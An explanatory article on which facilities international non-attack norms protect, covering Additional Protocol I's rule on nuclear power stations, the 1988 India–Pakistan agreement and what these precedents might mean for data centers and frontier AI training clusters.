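# Which facilities a non-attack norm covers, from safeguarded reactors to frontier training clusters

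## Non-attack norms, nuclear facilities and data centers

A non-attack norm is a rule or shared expectation that states will not attack a named class of facility, beyond the protection that every civilian object has in war. Nuclear facilities have the most developed rules of this kind. Since 1977 states have written them into two protocols to the Geneva Conventions (the core treaties on the conduct of war), an African regional treaty and an agreement between India and Pakistan. The scope of the ban differs from text to text. Mayhew (2025), in *Mitigating the Threat of Attacks on Nuclear Facilities*, notes that different actors define even "nuclear facility" slightly differently, and that this sometimes affects what a ban covers.

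In 2026 the same problem arose for data centers. Iranian missiles and drones hit Amazon data centers in the Gulf in March, and attackers struck data centers of the Russian company Yandex in October. Some strategists also want states to threaten to sabotage a rival's largest AI training projects. These attacks and proposals raise the question of whether states could agree to spare the data centers that serve ordinary customers while leaving the clusters that train the most powerful models unprotected. The nuclear rules are the obvious precedent, but it is unclear which of them fits.

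### Three layers of protection

An attack on another state's territory needs a justification, whether it hits a barracks or a reactor. Under Article 2(4) of the Charter of the United Nations, members must refrain from the threat or use of force against any state's territorial integrity or political independence. The Charter has two exceptions. The Security Council may authorize force under Article 42, and under Article 51 a state may defend itself, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs". States have long disputed how far self-defense extends before an attack has happened. The dispute matters for nuclear sites because governments that bomb them tend to argue that they are preventing a future weapon.

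The law of armed conflict governs how states fight. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization most closely associated with it, keeps it strictly separate from the law on when states may use force. According to the ICRC's *What is International Humanitarian Law*, the law of armed conflict binds all sides equally, whoever started the fighting and for whatever motive. It applies once one state uses armed force against another, so by that definition a single air raid in peacetime triggers it. An attack can therefore be unlawful even when the state carrying it out is acting in lawful self-defense, and hitting a lawful target does not make an aggressor's war any more legal.

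This second layer protects every civilian object through three principles. Distinction means attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack on a military objective if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires constant care to spare civilians, including checks that the target is what the attacker thinks it is.

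Non-attack norms form the third layer. The law of armed conflict already contains several: the ICRC lists cultural property, places of worship, drinking water installations, farmland, dams, dykes and nuclear power stations among the objects with specific protection. This layer adds most when an object becomes a military objective and loses its ordinary protection. A warehouse in that position may be attacked, subject to proportionality and precaution, but ICRC legal advisers Zeith and Giorgou explain in *Dangerous forces* that a nuclear power plant does not lose its special protection merely by becoming a military objective. They stress that the special rule does not weigh civilian harm against military advantage, so an attack that may release radiation and cause severe civilian losses is prohibited however large the advantage, with narrow exceptions.

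The third layer has gaps in membership, however. Mayhew counts 196 parties to the 1949 Geneva Conventions and 174 to Additional Protocol I of 1977, which contains the special rule for power plants in wars between states. Iran, Israel and the United States are bound by the Conventions but have not joined the Protocol. The amended Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material does not fill this gap, because it deals with sabotage of peaceful nuclear facilities by non-state actors and expressly excludes the activities of armed forces in armed conflict.

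### How a civilian building becomes a target

Everything in the second layer hangs on the term "military objective". Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, in the text that the United Nations publishes, defines civilian objects only as the remainder, meaning all objects that are not military objectives. To count as a military objective, an object must meet both parts of a test:

1. By its "nature, location, purpose or use", it makes an effective contribution to military action.
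2. Its total or partial destruction, capture or neutralization offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the time.

The ICRC's online casebook explains the four words in the first part. "Nature" is the object's intrinsic character, as with a tank. "Location" covers objects that matter because of where they are. "Use" is the object's current function, such as a school housing troops. "Purpose" is the use the enemy intends for it in the future, and the attacker must reasonably believe that the enemy has that intention, as when an army is about to take over a hotel as a headquarters but no soldier has moved in yet.

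Civilian status is therefore never permanent. According to the casebook, the drafters defined military objectives because they could not list them exhaustively, since objects become targets mostly through the enemy's use or the attacker's potential use. Weapons factories count as military objectives, and so, by general agreement, do extraction industries that supply them with raw materials.

"Purpose" is the difficult term to apply to both reactors and AI. Almost anything could serve an army one day. According to the casebook, without the phrase about the circumstances of the time, every object could become a military objective in the abstract. An attacker therefore needs reasonable grounds to believe that the enemy intends a military use, not merely that one is possible. But a half-built reactor or an unfinished AI model has no present military use, so an argument for striking it has to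 rest almost entirely on beliefs about the enemy's intentions.

The second part of the test requires a military advantage, so damage to a rival's economy or pressure on its government would not be enough by itself. Lawyers disagree about how much the words "effective" and "definite" narrow the test in practice. Article 52 also requires an attacker to presume that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is not contributing to military action if there is doubt.

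The attacker is the first to apply this test. The casebook describes legality as depending on the attacking side's assessment before the strike, which outsiders can rarely reconstruct because neither side publishes its military plans. That is a serious weakness if the aim is to reassure a building's owner that nobody will bomb it. But the test applies to almost everyone. The Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Definition of military objectives* describes the definition as customary law, binding even on states that never ratified the Protocol.

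### Nuclear facilities, and what inspectors can establish

Four kinds of installation recur in the nuclear cases, and they differ in how much harm an attack on them could cause and how much they could help a weapons program.

A power reactor splits uranium atoms to produce heat, which makes steam to drive a turbine. Most reactors use fuel enriched to a few percent uranium-235, the isotope that fissions easily. The core and the spent fuel stored nearby are intensely radioactive and need cooling even after shutdown. A shell can cause an accident without hitting the reactor. Zeith and Giorgou point to interrupted water or electricity, and to staff who cannot reach the plant or who make mistakes under strain.

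A research reactor produces neutrons for experiments, materials testing and medical isotopes. It is usually much smaller than a power reactor and generates no electricity for the grid. Some designs run on highly enriched uranium, and some are well suited to making plutonium, which can fuel a bomb.

An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium, today mostly by spinning uranium gas through long chains of centrifuges. No chain reaction takes place, and the gas is more a chemical hazard than a radiological one. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for power reactors can also enrich it to about 90 percent, the level weapons designers want, given time and some rearrangement.

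A reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel and separates the plutonium and leftover uranium. The plutonium can go into new reactor fuel or into a weapon. The liquid waste is among the most dangerous material in the nuclear industry.

Ranking facilities by the danger an attack would pose to civilians gives a different order from ranking them by their usefulness for making bombs. Danger to civilians is a strong reason to protect power reactors and reprocessing plants, but a much weaker reason to protect enrichment plants. A government worried about bombs would most want to target enrichment and reprocessing plants, and might have no interest in power reactors. Reprocessing plants are the hard case because they rank high on both.

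The usual way to separate peaceful nuclear work from weapons work is through safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to detect the diversion of nuclear material from peaceful use. A state declares what material it holds and where. Inspectors then compare its records with what they can count, weigh and sample, and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. The aim is to notice missing material early enough for other governments to react.

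Safeguards inspections do less than people often assume. Inspectors cannot stop a government from moving material, and they do not guard the site. They can look for signs of undeclared work elsewhere, but they cannot prove that none exists. Above all, they cannot certify intentions. A state might enrich uranium under camera surveillance for years, in full compliance, and then expel the inspectors. Other countries would then have only the breakout time to respond, which is the time a permitted facility would need to produce what the rule forbids.

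A clean inspection report is good evidence of how a plant is currently used, but much weaker evidence of its "purpose" under Article 52, which means its intended future use. A government that wants to bomb a safeguarded plant will base its case on that intended use.

### Data centers, training and inference

A data center is a building full of computers, with the power supply, cooling and network links that keep them running. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, count more than ten thousand worldwide. From outside they look like plain warehouses. Many do work with no special connection to AI, such as backups, websites and payments.

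AI work runs mostly on accelerators, chips built for AI computation, of which the graphics processing unit (GPU) is the best known. They are packed tightly and run hot. Vogt and Kollars put the power draw of an AI rack at over 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 15 for a rack of ordinary processors. The chips do two broad kinds of work, training and inference. Training sets or changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Inference uses the trained model to produce output, for instance when someone asks a chatbot a question or a bank screens a transaction.

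A frontier training cluster is a set of linked accelerators large enough to train a model at or beyond the current state of the art. The links matter as much as the number of chips, because chips working on one training run must keep exchanging results. Vogt and Kollars put the scale at over 100,000 GPUs and expect single runs to need up to a gigawatt of power soon. They estimate that inference infrastructure, which answers users' queries, needs about half as much power as a training facility. A twofold difference in power is a weak basis for a legal category, particularly because a large inference site can easily be bigger than a small training site.

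A single data center may hold hospital records, a chatbot, a training run and a defense ministry's software at once. The same accelerators can usually handle both training and inference, so a company that has finished a training run can earn money by using its chips to serve customers until the next run begins. Operators are also refitting older data centers with a mixture of ordinary processors, GPUs and other AI chips, and cloud companies rent space on shared machines to unrelated clients.

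*Military objectives*, in the International Cyber Law: Interactive Toolkit, collects national positions on when shared equipment can be attacked. Germany said in 2021 that civilian computers and networks can become military targets if they serve both civilian and military purposes. France took much the same view in 2019, subject to case-by-case analysis, proportionality and precaution. Costa Rica argued in 2023 for assessment at the lowest practical level, meaning each computer, cable or router that can be separated from the rest. That would keep most of a shared building civilian. A cyber operation might be precise enough to meet this standard, but a large bomb could not, so in an air raid only proportionality could protect the civilian racks.

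Of the four nuclear installations, the enrichment plant seems most similar to a large AI data center. Both contain many similar machines whose output depends on how the operator runs them, and neither holds a reactor's radioactive inventory. A non-attack rule for data centers would therefore need a different justification from the one for protecting power reactors.

### What to ask of each rule

A non-attack norm can cover a type of machine, a whole site, or everything within a region. Its coverage usually follows from why states agreed to it, and there are four main possible reasons.

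If a norm covers facilities based on the danger an attack would pose to civilians, an attacker can assess that danger without trusting the owner, because the radioactive inventory does not depend on anyone's motives. A norm based on peaceful purpose covers more facilities. Mayhew recounts that in 1983 the IAEA's General Conference, where all its member states sit, declared that states should explicitly prohibit all armed attacks on nuclear installations devoted to peaceful purposes. However, the plants that states most want to bomb are generally those whose purpose is disputed. Inspection replaces the argument about purpose with something observable, but the owner has to let inspectors in. A list avoids the argument. India and Pakistan exchange the coordinates of their nuclear facilities every year, peaceful or not, and neither verifies the other's list. Each has to tell its main adversary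 where its installations are, and each promises to spare installations that may serve the other's weapons program.

Someone must also certify that a given building qualifies. This may be the owner, through a list of its own facilities, an international inspectorate, or the attacker, as in the general law of targeting. A broad rule may protect very little in a crisis if only the attacker decides which buildings it covers.

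Finally, the rules differ on when protection ends. An ordinary civilian object loses protection when it becomes a military objective. Additional Protocol I sets a much higher threshold for nuclear power plants, and Additional Protocol II, which covers civil wars, allows no exception to their protection. Zeith and Giorgou raise the possibility of requiring a warning with a time limit, as the rules on medical units do, so that the side misusing a site can stop before the site loses protection. This could matter a great deal for a data center whose operator can switch from inference to training, because without a required warning, a rival that suspected a forbidden training run might treat protection as already lost and strike immediately.

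## Additional Protocol I, which protects only power reactors

Article 56 of Additional Protocol I gives special protection in wars between states to dams, dykes and "nuclear electrical generating stations", because breaking one open could release water or radiation onto people nearby. The US military has analyzed the article in detail twice and reached opposite conclusions. Walter Slocombe's *Protocols I and II* (1977), a Pentagon memo to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, enclosed an analysis by the Defense Department's Law of War Working Group that found the article acceptable. The Joint Chiefs' *Review of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions* (1985) rejected the article.

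### What the ban covers

The phrase "nuclear electrical generating stations" covers facilities that generate electricity, regardless of who owns the reactor, whether inspectors visit, or what else the reactor makes. Spent fuel kept at the plant seems to count as part of the station, since Zeith and Giorgou treat the storage tanks as components of it.

Article 56 bars attacks on nuclear power stations "even where these objects are military objectives". According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the negotiators assumed that everything it protects would already be a military objective. Armed forces often see power stations as targets. *What Is America's Obligation to Avert Targeting Power Reactors?*, from the US nonproliferation institute NPEC, cites the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, which holds that electric power stations are generally important enough to qualify as military objectives.

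The ban applies only if an attack "may cause" a release and "consequent severe losses" among civilians. The drafters first wrote "likely to", and the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that the change to "may" obliged an attacker to guarantee that no such losses would follow. Zeith and Giorgou, relying on the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, also say the attacker must show that the attack cannot have these effects.

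The 1977 Working Group read the same condition more permissively. According to the analysis that Slocombe enclosed, an independent study had shown that an attacker could often stop a nuclear plant from producing power without causing a release, and Article 56 does not forbid such an attack. Hitting the power lines would be an obvious way to do this, but it could still lead to a release, because those lines can also carry power to the plant. John Carlson, in *Prohibition of military attacks on nuclear facilities*, explains that the fuel in a shut-down reactor needs cooling for many months, perhaps a year or more, using electricity from the grid or from emergency diesel generators. In September 2022 shelling cut off all outside power to Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant.

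The meaning of "severe" is even less certain. The Joint Chiefs of Staff found little in the negotiating record about how many deaths it meant. States may mark protected sites with three orange circles. The Chiefs expected defenders to put up the sign if there was any chance of civilian casualties, while attackers would probably dismiss it unless hundreds or thousands of people were in danger. Zeith and Giorgou would also count illnesses that appear years later and deaths from contaminated food and water, which would make the threshold much easier to reach.

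A power reactor that has never held fuel has no radioactive material to release, so Article 56 gives it no special protection. Carlson recounts that Iraq bombed Iran's two unfinished power reactors at Bushehr several times between 1984 and 1987. Article 56 would not have covered them unless they already held fuel.

The ban also covers other military objectives at or near a station if attacking them could cause the same kind of release. The parties must try to avoid placing military objectives there. They may still defend the station, but only with weapons suited to repelling an attack on it. The article also forbids attacking any of these objects in reprisal.

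### When protection ends

A station loses its special protection if it provides electric power "in regular, significant and direct support of military operations" and attacking it is the only feasible way to end that support. Zeith and Giorgou explain that all three adjectives must apply, so the supply must be more than occasional, have a real effect on operations, and be closely and immediately linked to them. Attacking the station is not the only feasible way if the attacker can cut the supply further down the distribution network.

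The protocol protects dams more strictly than nuclear plants. A dam loses protection only if someone uses it for something other than its normal function, such as carrying a main supply road, while a nuclear plant can lose protection just by supplying electricity. The Joint Chiefs of Staff complained that powering a military base could end a nuclear plant's immunity, but that a hydroelectric dam powering the same base would keep its immunity.

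The main dispute is over the word "direct". According to the analysis Slocombe enclosed, the conference committee that negotiated the article thought that producing arms, ammunition and military equipment would qualify as direct support, but that producing civilian goods the army also used probably would not. Zeith and Giorgou, again following the ICRC commentary, say that supplying power to defense factories is not direct support, and neither is feeding a shared grid the military relies on. The negotiating record and the ICRC's later interpretation therefore differ on arms factories, and an attacker can choose whichever suits it.

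The shared grid makes this worse. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that nobody can trace electricity from a particular plant to a particular customer. Under the ICRC's interpretation, that uncertainty should usually protect the plant, but a government looking for a justification to attack could argue that any plant on the grid helps to power the enemy's army.

Carlson sees a contradiction in Article 56, because its exception may allow an attack that causes severe civilian losses, yet the article also preserves all the other protection that civilians have under international law. The two provisions are consistent if the exception lifts only the article's special ban on attack. The attacker must still satisfy proportionality and take all practical precautions against a release. Zeith and Giorgou find it hard to imagine an attack that spreads radioactive contamination meeting those requirements.

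Criminal liability is narrower than the ban in Article 56. Under Article 85, a deliberate attack on one of these installations is a grave breach, the Protocol's most serious class of violation, only if the attacker knows that it will cause excessive civilian losses. A commander who took a forbidden risk without knowing that such losses would follow could violate Article 56 without committing a grave breach.

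### What falls outside the rule

Vassileva (2024), in *Dirty Warfare?*, lists the main facilities that the wording leaves out:

- research reactors
- enrichment plants
- fuel fabrication plants
- reprocessing plants
- spent fuel storage facilities

Carlson adds stores of high-level radioactive waste. He argues that large research reactors, reprocessing plants and both kinds of store also deserve protection because attacks on them could release substantial radiation, but he does not make this case for enrichment plants.

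The general law of armed conflict still protects all these facilities, and the Protocol presumes civilian use in case of doubt. The parties may not attack civilian objects as reprisals. Attackers must include radiation casualties when they assess proportionality, and take feasible precautions to reduce them. Article 55 prohibits methods of warfare that may be expected to cause widespread, long-term and severe environmental damage that endangers the population's health or survival.

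Some of this protection is weaker for states outside the Protocol. According to NPEC, the Pentagon manual does not recognize a presumption under customary law that objects are civilian. The ICRC's study of customary law does include a rule on installations containing dangerous forces, but it requires only "particular care" when attacking them and does not prohibit attacks. Vassileva notes that the rule also appears in Russian military guidelines.

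### Why the drafters kept the class narrow

The ICRC proposed immunity for dams, dykes and nuclear power stations in draft rules in 1956. When states negotiated the Protocols in the 1970s, they first intended nuclear power plants as an example of a wider class of facilities. Carlson reports that they could not agree to include others. The final text introduces its list with "namely", which makes the list exhaustive. The conference adopted the article by consensus, so it covered only what the more reluctant governments would accept.

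The conference also defeated efforts to add oil storage to the list, according to the analysis Slocombe enclosed. The Working Group saw military advantages in a short list because commanders could identify the protected objects at the start of a war and treat them as a special group of targets. It also expected Western countries to depend far more on nuclear power than communist ones in the coming decades, and counted the protection of their plants as "a strong plus".

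Zeith and Giorgou note that the ICRC has since recommended that states apply the same rules to other dangerous installations, such as chemical plants and petroleum refineries. Article 56 itself urges states to make further agreements to protect objects containing dangerous forces. Ludovica Castelli reports in *Europe, Nuclear Risks, and the Politics of Restraint* (2025) that two NATO countries, France and the United Kingdom, were wary even of the existing rule and refused to promise absolute protection to installations that might contribute to an enemy's war effort.

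### The American objections

Accounts of the US position often merge the 1977 and 1985 reviews. In *How can we protect nuclear facilities?*, written for the European Consortium for Political Research, Castelli quotes Slocombe as saying that the Protocol article had to be complex to preserve essential military requirements along with "a degree of protection". The remark comes from the Working Group's analysis, not Slocombe's covering memo. The Group was defending the text and thought its complicated wording would cause few problems because armed forces always plan attacks on such objects thoroughly.

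The Working Group found the adopted text of the article "generally consistent" with the US position and saw no need for a reservation to it, although it disliked the ban on reprisals. Castelli's 2025 paper also says the Pentagon review called the article "unacceptable", but the Working Group applied that word to the ICRC's earlier draft. Slocombe only asked the Joint Chiefs whether they had military objections to the Protocols.

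Eight years later, the Joint Chiefs of Staff advised against ratifying Protocol I, and wanted the United States to enter a reservation to Article 56 if it did ratify. Besides the problems with "severe", "may" and the power grid, they warned that the article could create safe havens. Anti-aircraft guns at a reactor might affect the route of bombers heading elsewhere, and nobody could tell whether a radar there was defending only the plant. Infantry could lawfully try to capture a plant, they pointed out, yet might not be allowed to fire at the pillboxes defending it.

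The Chiefs assumed that capturing a plant with infantry would create no danger of destroying it, but Russia's capture of Zaporizhzhia is a reason to doubt that such captures are safe. Carlson writes that when Russian forces took the site in March 2022, shelling damaged several buildings but not the reactors, and that the Ukrainian staff then had to run the plant under occupation.

### States outside the Protocol

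Four of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Israel, India and Pakistan) have not joined Protocol I, and neither has Iran. The United States, Pakistan and Iran signed but never ratified it. Carlson argues that signatories must still avoid acts that would defeat the Protocol's object and purpose, but that general duty is a weak basis for holding a government to the details of Article 56.

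The article might not bind the United States even if it became customary law. A new customary rule does not bind a state that has persistently objected to it, which is why the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended announcing US opposition to the articles they found unacceptable.

None of the three states involved in the June 2025 attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities was a party to Additional Protocol I. Russia, which occupies the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, is a party. Carlson explains that Russia's partial withdrawal in 2019 applied only to the Protocol's fact-finding commission and left the substantive rules in force.

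### Danger or peaceful purpose

In the 1980s states considered new ways to define the facilities a wider ban should cover. In 1981 Sweden told the multilateral disarmament forum in Geneva that bombing a nuclear installation could have effects like those of a radiological weapon, which spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Castelli writes that Sweden therefore wanted the planned ban on radiological weapons to also cover attacks on nuclear installations, including dangerous ones that Article 56 leaves out.

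States worried that some protected facilities might be making nuclear weapons. Carlson reports that another proposal addressed this concern by covering only facilities under IAEA safeguards.

A definition based on danger needs a size threshold, because nuclear facilities range from small laboratory reactors to large power plants. A limit on thermal power might work for reactors, but a waste store would need a limit on the amount of radioactive material. In Völkerrechtsblog's *From Iran to Zaporizhzhia* (2026), Janakan Muthukumar, a doctoral researcher in law, describes how the danger varies between facilities. Many research reactors hold small amounts of radioactive material, and an attack on one would probably have more local effects. Spent fuel pools can be extremely dangerous, depending on how much fuel they hold, how long it has cooled and how the operator has arranged it.

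The two approaches also differ on military reactors. A peaceful-purpose rule would exclude a reactor that makes plutonium for bombs, while Sweden's reasoning favors including it because its radiation is just as harmful to people nearby.

The table applies both approaches to some typical cases, before any exception for military use.

| Facility | Article 56 | Any facility that could cause mass radiological harm | Any peaceful facility |
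|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian power reactor in operation | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Operating power reactor that also makes plutonium for weapons | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Civilian power reactor under construction, without fuel | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Military reactor that generates no electricity | Not covered | Covered if large enough | Not covered |
| Peaceful reprocessing plant | Not covered | Covered if large enough | Covered |
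| Peaceful enrichment plant | Not covered | Usually not covered | Covered |

States have sometimes cited both danger to civilians and peaceful purpose as grounds for protecting facilities. A 1990 resolution of the IAEA's General Conference, which Carlson quotes, called for a ban on attacking installations that could release radioactivity. It also referred to facilities "devoted to peaceful purposes" and to safeguards as a reliable way to verify peaceful use. A 2009 decision applied to installations in operation or under construction. Of the two grounds, only peaceful purpose can explain why an unfinished reactor should be covered.

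### Protection without a test of innocence

Article 56 is meant to protect people from radiation, so proof that a reactor's owner is building a bomb does not help justify an attack under it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought this unreasonable. They observed that a plant loses protection only if its electricity is put to military use, so one that made plutonium for nuclear weapons would stay protected.

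Article 56 protects a power reactor whatever its owner's motives, because those motives do not change the danger to people downwind. It gives no special protection to the reprocessing plant that would separate the reactor's plutonium, so an attacker has other options. But a power reactor that supplies a weapons program may be better protected than an enrichment plant that has passed every inspection, which is awkward for anyone who wants to reward good behavior.

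Danger is also hard to assess. The likely losses depend not only on the amount of radioactive material in a reactor but also on the attacker's weapons, the state of the backup systems, the number of trained staff still at work and how many people live nearby. Zeith and Giorgou consider all of these factors and accept that the attacker may not know some of them. They conclude that an attacker who cannot rule out severe losses should not attack. A government convinced that it will one day face a nuclear weapon may be less cautious.

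### Too narrow and too elastic

In his June 2026 Völkerrechtsblog article, Muthukumar argues that Article 56 covers too few facilities and that its exception is too easy to interpret broadly. He warns that if attackers can satisfy the exception with general claims that a site has been militarized, they can use Article 56 to justify their attacks. He also thinks the usual proportionality test works poorly when nobody can reliably estimate the chance, path or duration of a radioactive release.

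Muthukumar accepts much of the argument that the general rules of targeting fill the gap, so he proposes a stricter interpretation of existing law instead of a new treaty. A state that invokes the exception would need credible evidence about the particular plant. At the most dangerous sites, there would be a strong presumption against damaging the cooling systems, containment, emergency power or outside power connections. Attackers would have to record their risk assessment before the strike and prefer reversible measures where those could achieve the same military aim. He treats military activity near an operating plant as a danger in itself, citing reports of a projectile that landed near Bushehr.

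These measures would help most at sites where an attack could spread a lot of radiation. Proportionality alone might strongly protect a reprocessing plant full of liquid waste, because the expected civilian harm could be enormous. Enrichment plants would gain little, since bombing one usually puts far fewer civilians at risk. Muthukumar's proposal leaves lower-risk facilities under the ordinary rules, with more attention to effects on dangerous sites nearby. A wider rule based on danger would therefore still not give special protection to most enrichment plants, and probably not to most data centers.

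## The India–Pakistan agreement and the African treaty, which also cover enrichment plants

In 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear sites. A treaty that opened for signature in 1996 bans nuclear weapons across Africa and includes a similar promise. Both texts protect enrichment and reprocessing plants, which Article 56 of Additional Protocol I does not cover. The 1988 agreement also protects plants that make material for nuclear weapons, even if they have never been inspected.

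### What the 1988 agreement covers

The *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988), hosted online by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonproliferation group, has three articles. It bars each country from taking part in any action "aimed at" destroying or damaging a "nuclear installation or facility" on the other's territory. Its definition of such facilities covers power reactors, research reactors, fuel fabrication, and "uranium enrichment, isotopes separation and reprocessing facilities". It also covers any other installation with nuclear fuel or materials "in any form", and any establishment that stores significant quantities of radioactive material.

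The India–Pakistan agreement's definition doesn't require a facility to have a peaceful purpose or be under safeguards, and there is no exception for sites that support military operations. The Tribune's *India, Pak uphold pact on not hitting each other's nuclear installations* describes the agreement as covering civilian infrastructure, but the text contains no such limit. Ruhee Neog, an Indian specialist in nuclear policy, writes more accurately in APLN's *Targeting Nuclear Facilities During War* that, on paper, each side protects the other's entire nuclear enterprise. The words "in any form" may even cover a warhead store, since warheads contain nuclear material, though the agreement never mentions weapons. States have therefore agreed at least once not to attack nuclear sites that are neither civilian nor under inspection.

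The words "aimed at" limit the ban. An air force that bombs a base beside a nuclear site has arguably not broken the agreement, even if it endangers the site. Article 56 is stricter because its ban can extend to military objectives near a power station. The 1988 text also does not address unfinished sites. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024), the most detailed study of the pact, lists their status among the questions the two governments have never settled. Mehmood also recommends a separate understanding on cyberattacks, although "any action" looks broad enough to include them.

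### How the lists work

India and Pakistan must tell each other the latitude and longitude of their nuclear installations and facilities on 1 January each year and whenever something changes. Officials exchange the lists at the same time in New Delhi and Islamabad. Each government writes its own list, and nobody inspects the sites to check it. Both governments publicize the exchange but keep the lists secret.

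The only public lists are from 1999. Mehmood found that they give positions in degrees and minutes, without seconds, so rounding alone leaves an uncertainty of about two kilometers. The listed point may itself be two to five kilometers from the site, and for some sensitive installations India and Pakistan give the position of a nearby town. He calculates that a site could lie anywhere in a circle with a radius of up to six kilometers, an area of up to about 113 square kilometers.

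The imprecision answers one criticism of the pact, that the lists would help an enemy plan a surprise attack. But it makes the lists less useful for avoiding accidents, because a pilot cannot tell from them which building to spare. Mehmood presumes that both armed forces program the coordinates into their weapons as places not to hit. He has no direct evidence for this, and he acknowledges that outsiders cannot check secret war plans. Programming in the coordinates would also work only if the armed forces treated the whole circle as off limits, and a circle that large could easily contain an air base.

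A listing shows only that the owner admits to having a nuclear site near a certain point, not what the site does or that the list is complete. A week after the first exchange of lists in 1992, a news agency quoted anonymous Pakistani officials as saying that India had left out important sites. Neither government confirmed the story.

Mehmood argues that leaving sites out would not break the agreement anyway, because it lets each government choose what to list. That reading is generous, since the article on lists refers to each party's "nuclear installations and facilities" and has no wording that permits omissions. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) describes the duty as covering the installations and facilities "falling within its definition", which also sounds like all of them. The difference hardly matters in practice, because neither government has ever publicly accused the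 other of breaking this article, according to Mehmood, who thinks the flexibility suits both.

It is less clear whether the agreement protects unlisted sites. The ban on attack covers "any" nuclear installation and does not mention the lists, so the most natural reading is that it protects undeclared sites too, but Mehmood treats the question as open. An attacker could claim that it did not know the site was nuclear, and the owner could respond only by admitting to a site it had hidden. A government that keeps a plant secret by leaving it off the list therefore probably loses some protection.

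### Why two rivals accepted it

Pakistan wanted the agreement because it feared an air raid. Akhtar and Neog (2024), in *Through the Sands of Time*, trace this fear to Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor. According to Mehmood, Pakistan then received intelligence from several sources that India might bomb its enrichment plants, alone or with Israel or the Soviet forces in Afghanistan. In 1983 Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist, Munir Ahmad Khan, warned his Indian counterpart at an IAEA meeting in Vienna that Pakistan would respond to an attack by striking nuclear facilities in Mumbai. The warning was credible because Pakistan was acquiring American F-16 fighters that could attack Indian installations.

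In December 1985 India's prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, and Pakistan's president, Zia-ul-Haq, promised at a joint press conference not to attack each other's nuclear sites. Turning the promise into a treaty took three rounds of talks. The main dispute was over a Pakistani proposal for regular contacts to oversee the agreement. India suspected that these would lead to mutual inspections, which Pakistan had long wanted. Pakistan denied any such plan but dropped the clause in June 1988 to secure a deal, which therefore included no inspections. The two foreign secretaries signed the agreement that December, during a summit between Gandhi and Pakistan's new prime minister, Benazir Bhutto.

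The broad definition suited India and Pakistan because neither had acknowledged its weapons program. A rule limited to peaceful facilities would have started an argument about Pakistan's enrichment plants, the sites it most wanted to protect. A safeguards condition would have excluded any plant that its owner refused to open to inspectors. The agreement avoided both problems by covering everything nuclear. Mehmood reports one interpretation in which "installation" was a discreet word for military sites and "facility" meant peaceful ones, so using both words could cover weapons work without either government having to admit to any.

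Some scholars think India had a more calculating motive, and tolerated Pakistan's weapons program to make its own look more legitimate. Mehmood disagrees, citing Indian ministers who told parliament that the aim was to reassure Pakistan and improve relations, and that India's policy on Pakistan's program had not changed. This is fairly weak evidence, since ministers would have said much the same in either case. The United States encouraged the pact and hoped the two countries would also agree not to make or test nuclear weapons, but both tested them in May 1998.

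### The conflict of May 2025

The most serious recent test came in May 2025, when India and Pakistan fought for four days. International Crisis Group (2025) reports that on 9–10 May India attacked three Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, where Pakistan's military has its headquarters. Pakistan attacked air bases and military installations deep inside India. A ceasefire followed on the evening of 10 May.

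Rumors soon spread that India had also hit a nuclear site in the Kirana Hills, in Pakistan's Sargodha district. The War Zone, a defense news site, reported that Pakistan had once used the hills for nuclear testing, and that according to Indian accounts they now hold a nuclear weapons store connected to the adjacent air base. The unconfirmed reports described an attack with loitering munitions (drones that circle before they strike) and bunker-penetrating weapons.

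India said it had hit the air base at Sargodha, according to Scroll's *No radiation leak at any Pakistan nuclear facility, says global atomic agency*. But its director general of air operations, Air Marshal A. K. Bharti, denied hitting the Kirana Hills, "whatever is there". The IAEA, as quoted in Rediff's *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan* (2025), said that, based on the information available to it, no Pakistani nuclear facility had leaked or released radiation.

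The IAEA's statement is good evidence that there was no radiological accident, but a bomb could still have hit the hills, because a strike on a hardened tunnel need not release radioactive material. Outsiders do not know whether Pakistan lists the site. If the site holds warheads, the agreement's broad definition would probably protect it even if it is unlisted, and a deliberate strike would be the first known breach. A stray bomb meant for the air base would probably not count as a breach, because the agreement prohibits actions "aimed at" damaging a nuclear facility.

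India and Pakistan exchanged lists again on 1 January 2026. News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026), from India's state broadcaster, counts this as the 35th consecutive exchange. Relations were still frozen after the fighting, according to Rediff's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations* (2026). The exchange suggests that both governments still find the agreement worth keeping, though handing over a list is much easier than refraining from attacking the listed sites during a war.

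### Why the agreement has lasted

Mutual vulnerability is probably the main reason. Each country has nuclear sites that the other could hit, and each would expect retaliation. But this was already true before the agreement. India did not bomb Pakistan's enrichment plants between 1982 and 1985, when Pakistani fears were greatest and there was no pact. Fear of retaliation may have been enough to prevent an attack, and the agreement may have added little.

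On the morning of its first nuclear tests in May 1998, Pakistan summoned India's high commissioner and warned of the consequences of any attack on its nuclear sites, because it had intelligence reports of a planned joint raid by India and Israel. Pakistan still did not feel safe, although the agreement had been binding for seven years. India replied by citing its commitment to the agreement, which at least gave it a quick and credible way to deny the reports. The US government concluded that an attack was unlikely.

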